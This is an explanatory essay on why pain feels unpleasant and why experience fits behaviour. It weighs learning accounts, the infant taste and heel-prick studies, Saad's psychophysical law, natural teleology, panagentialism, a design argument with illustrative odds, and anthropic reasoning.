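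The inborn tendencies explain where learning starts, but not why a sensation that the brain has marked for avoidance feels bad. Under different psychophysical laws, marking a sensation this way might have made it delightful, and babies would have learned to avoid injury just as quickly while enjoying how it felt. Zietsch answers that interpreting a sensation as bad is simply what we mean by its feeling unpleasant. His proposal therefore resembles the attitudinal theories, on which dislike makes a sensation unpleasant, and it seems to reverse the order of explanation in the same way.

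Learning may therefore explain why one sensation rather than another came to be unpleasant, but it doesn't explain why having a sensation one is trying to avoid feels awful at all.

### Does learning rule out epiphenomenalism?

Zietsch thinks his proposal is compatible with physicalism, interactionism and panpsychism, but not with epiphenomenalism. He argues that sensations become part of learned associations that affect behaviour. If sensations are non-physical, they must therefore affect the physical world, though only indirectly.

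An epiphenomenalist could give almost the same account. Suppose that injury produces a brain state, and that this state causes the sensation. The brain could learn to treat the state as a sign of danger, and the sensation could become unpleasant as the brain changed, without having any effect itself. The proposal conflicts with epiphenomenalism only if the brain learns about the sensation and not merely about the state that causes it. Nothing in the behaviour of babies or animals seems to show whether the brain learns about the sensation or only about the state.

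Physicalists who identify the sensation with the brain state don't have to choose between them, but they must accept that the brain can detect and learn about its own states, which is not an extravagant assumption.

### Sweet liquids, bitter liquids and heel pricks

Newborn babies already prefer some tastes to others, which one might not expect if people had to learn which sensations are bad. *Developmental changes in the acceptance of the five basic tastes* reports that newborns accept sweet tastes and reject bitter ones, and can tell tastes apart within a few hours of birth. They prefer sweeter solutions, up to a certain concentration. In the experiment described in *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities* (1983), researchers filmed babies' faces and scored them without knowing what the babies had tasted. Particular expressions went with particular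 tastes, and stronger solutions produced them more often.

Zietsch points out that associative learning seems to begin before birth, and there is good evidence that babies learn about flavours in the womb. In 2000, for instance, Benoist Schaal and colleagues found that newborns whose mothers had eaten anise-flavoured sweets late in pregnancy liked the smell of anise more than other newborns did. But it is hard to see how an unborn baby could learn that bitterness is bad. It cannot eat a poisonous plant, and it gets its food through the umbilical cord, whatever it tastes.

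A better reply is that selection has prepared us to accept sweet substances and reject bitter ones. A newborn could then spit out a bitter liquid before it had learned to find the taste unpleasant. We can't tell from its face whether it already does. According to *Facial configurations in newborns*, from How Emotions Are Made, a baby who wrinkles her nose at a taste is not necessarily disgusted. Babies also look surprised when nothing surprising has happened, because they tend to raise their eyebrows when their mouths are open.

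The same reply can be made about pain. Hospitals take blood from newborns by pricking the heel with a small blade. *Behavioural discrimination of noxious stimuli in infants is dependent on brain maturation* compared real pricks with a control in which the researchers turned the device so that the blade did not pierce the skin. According to *The fetal pain paradox*, 69% of the babies made a facial response to the real prick and 24% to the control. Their facial responses to the two began to differ at about 33 weeks after the start of pregnancy, roughly seven weeks before a typical birth. *Premature infants display discriminable behavioral, physiological, and brain responses* combined facial expressions with heart rate, brain activity and leg movements. From these measures, a computer program could distinguish a real prick from a harmless one nearly 80% of the time, even in babies of 28 to 31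 weeks.

None of these responses shows that the babies found the prick unpleasant. *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants* found that in stressed newborns, the brain's response to a heel prick can differ from what their behaviour suggests.

Newborns learn quickly from painful events. In *Conditioning and Hyperalgesia in Newborns Exposed to Repeated Heel Lances* (2002), Taddio, Shah and colleagues compared 21 babies who had repeated heel pricks in their first day or so, because their mothers had diabetes, with 21 other babies. The first group learned to anticipate pain. When staff later took blood from a vein, the typical baby in this group grimaced for about 82% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group.

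This would be expected if pain becomes worse as babies learn what accompanies it. But the usual explanation is that the pricks were unpleasant from the start and the babies learned to fear the preparations for them. Repeated injury can also make the nervous system more sensitive. However, *Early Neonatal Pain* reviews studies in which babies who had undergone more procedures reacted less strongly to the next one. Illness or exhaustion might explain these weaker reactions, but a simple learning theory does not predict them.

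The woman who first felt pain at 39 reportedly rather enjoyed it. She had had no chance to associate the sensation with injury, so her case fits Zietsch's proposal better than any of the babies' cases do, though the evidence about her reaction is thin. The proposal would be easier to assess if more people gained the ability to feel pain as adults and could describe their first few experiences of it in detail.

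### A law that makes feelings lead to sensible actions

Bradford Saad has suggested that a fundamental law of nature might make experiences tend to cause the responses they justify. Pain, for example, gives you a reason to stop whatever is causing it, and seeing a tree gives you a reason to believe that there is a tree in front of you. Saad introduced the law in 2019 mainly to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain in physical terms, but it also applies to pleasure and pain.

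Suppose two animals step on hot embers, and one feels pain while the other feels pleasure. Pain is a reason to move away and pleasure is a reason to stay, so under Saad's law the first animal tends to move away and the second to stay. The second will probably leave fewer offspring. After many generations, nearly all the surviving animals will find burns painful. This is Spencer's explanation again, but Saad's law rules out the reversed case that James could not exclude, in which pleasure drives animals away.

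The law has serious problems. If pain moves the body in a way that brain activity alone would not, physics is incomplete, and physiologists have found no sign of that. People also put off going to the dentist, so the law can't make everyone do what they have most reason to do. *Psychophysical Harmony* notes that Saad's law is subject to certain constraints, but until someone specifies them, it is hard to say what behaviour the law predicts. We can also ask why nature should have a law about reasons when the other fundamental laws concern things like mass and charge.

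Cutter and Crummett describe a version of the law that leaves physics unchanged. Instead, each brain state produces whichever experience best justifies what that state does. The state that makes an animal withdraw would produce pain, because pain is a good reason to withdraw. The feelings would match the behaviour perfectly but need not influence it. This would explain the match while leaving epiphenomenalism true, so natural selection would not have favoured experience itself.

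Thomas Nagel's proposal is more general. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he suggests that nature tends towards producing things of value, including conscious and rational beings, although nobody intended it. Philosophers call this natural teleology. Such a tendency would make laws that produce sensible, feeling animals less surprising. But Nagel doesn't specify how strong the tendency is or how it affects particular brains, so his proposal gives us much less reason than Saad's to expect burns in particular to hurt.

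Philip Goff began with a related puzzle about thoughts. Someone who walks to the fridge for a beer usually wants one and believes there is beer in the fridge. If thoughts are experiences that don't consist in anything the brain does, the person could have taken the same walk while believing the fridge was empty. In 2018 Goff considered solving the puzzle with laws that involve value. He later defended panagentialism, the view that even the simplest matter has experiences and is disposed to respond to them rationally. Animals would then avoid pain because responding sensibly to experience is part of what matter does.

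This avoids adding a special law for brains, but it requires particles to respond rationally, when they seem only to obey the laws of physics. It also shares Russellian monism's problem of explaining how the experiences of particles could combine into an animal's.

### The argument for a designer

Cutter and Crummett think that God is a good explanation of the match. A world in which people seek what feels good and avoid what feels bad is better than one in which they flee from pleasure and inflict pain on those they love. A good and powerful creator would therefore have some reason to choose laws that produce the first kind of world. If nobody chose the laws, there is no reason to expect them to produce such a world. Cutter and Crummett apply this argument only to the laws, and accept that, given that pain leads to avoidance, natural selection can explain why injuries cause pain.

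To see how strong the evidence is, they multiply our prior odds that God exists by how many times more likely the match is if God exists. Suppose atheism starts out ten times as probable as theism, so the odds on theism are 1 to 10. If the match is 50 times more likely under theism, the new odds are 50 to 10, or 5 to 1, and the probability that God exists rises from about 9% to about 83%.

The match can support theism even if it would be unlikely given God, as long as it would be even less likely without God. For example, if the stars spelled out a religious message, that would be strong evidence for God. Hardly anyone would have expected God to write that particular message, but it would be far less expected if there were no God.

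The figure of 50 is only an illustration, and Cutter and Crummett consider it very conservative. It looks less conservative if a few simple laws govern all our pleasures and pains. On one of the earlier estimates, the match had a 1 in 9 chance of occurring without any explanation. Even if God would certainly have produced the match, it would be only nine times likelier on theism, and the probability of God's existence would rise to about 47%. If the chance was 1 in 2, that probability would rise to only 17%. Cutter and Crummett can answer that pleasure and pain are only part of their evidence. Round things also look round to us, and what we say about our experiences is usually true. Each of these matches could raise the figure if it doesn't follow from the same laws as the others.

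The starting odds matter just as much. For someone who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for theism, the same multiplication gives odds of 1 to 20, or a probability of about 5%. Adam Pautz, whom Cutter and Crummett quote, suspects that the starting probability may be extremely low. He asks why we shouldn't believe instead in a God who mainly wanted to create cheese, since there is so much cheese on Earth. If such a God existed, we would expect to find a lot of cheese, but nobody takes the hypothesis seriously.

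Cutter and Crummett reply that a cheese-loving God is improbable because the preference is arbitrary, whereas a God who knows everything would know which things are valuable and would presumably want to create them. They also think that a mind with unlimited power, knowledge and goodness is a fairly simple hypothesis. This is a good answer to the parody, though it assumes that knowing something to be good gives even God a motive to create it. People who doubt that a mind could exist without a brain, or that unlimited power is a simple property, will still consider such a God improbable from the start.

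Pautz also mentions a God who loves suffering. This version is harder to dismiss because a cruel designer would make injuries hurt, though it would have less reason to make food taste good. Animals in traps and people with incurable illnesses suffer even when the pain can't help them avoid anything. A kinder designer might have warned us of injury with mild discomfort, or made us respond more readily to it. If the odds of 1:10 don't already take suffering into account, and suffering is 20 times less likely on theism than on atheism, the final odds for theism fall from 5:1 to 1:4.

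Cutter and Crummett accept that suffering may count against God, but they think the match could be strong enough evidence to outweigh it. They say the match also supports belief in a creator who has limited power or is not perfectly good, and views like Nagel's, in which nature has purposes but no creator. These alternatives make suffering easier to explain, but they weaken the evidence for God in the traditional sense because they share whatever support the match provides.

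Another proposed explanation involves neither God nor purpose. Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, supposes that all possible worlds exist, including those with very different psychophysical laws. Only creatures whose experiences seem to them a reliable and fairly complete guide to their surroundings could take science or philosophy seriously. So anyone who wonders about the match will be in a world where experience appears to fit the rest of nature.

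This might explain why apples look like apples to us. It works less well for pain, because it seems a physicist could enjoy burns, pull away from them anyway, and still study the world perfectly well. Cutter and Crummett make a similar point against explanations that rely on many universes. Those explanations also require an enormous number of universes we can't observe, which is hardly a smaller assumption than that of a designer.

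### What would be left for selection to do?

These proposals have different consequences for the hypothesis that experience was selected for.

| Proposal | What it has to assume | Was there selection for experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Sensations start out neutral, and the brain can learn about them | Perhaps for having sensations, but not for pain's being unpleasant from the start |
| Saad's law | There are real reasons, and feelings move the body because of them | Yes, if feelings have effects that physical causes would not have had alone |
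| The reversed law | Brain states produce the feelings that justify what they do | No, if feelings are non-physical and have no effects |
| Nagel's natural teleology | Nature tends towards what is valuable | Only if feelings affect behaviour, which the proposal leaves open |
| Panagentialism | All matter has experiences and responds to them rationally | Possibly for the experiences of whole animals, but not for experience as such |
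| Design | A creator exists and could choose the psychophysical laws | Only if the creator gave feelings effects |

On the learning account, selection favoured inborn reactions to threats and an ability to learn from them. It may also have favoured sensations if they made learning easier, but any sensation that reliably accompanied injury would have served this purpose.

A designer could have matched feelings to behaviour without letting the feelings influence it. Cutter and Crummett begin by assuming that experience is non-physical and that physics is complete, in which case a feeling is at best a redundant cause. Someone who accepts their argument in that form can explain why burns hurt but has no reason to think that the pain ever helped an animal survive.

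Of these proposals, only Saad's law offers a definite explanation of both the match and selection for experience. It is also the easiest to refute directly with physiological evidence, because it requires feelings to affect the brain. The learning account assumes much less about the universe, and researchers can test parts of it on people and animals, but it assumes without explanation that a sensation we have learned to avoid will feel bad.
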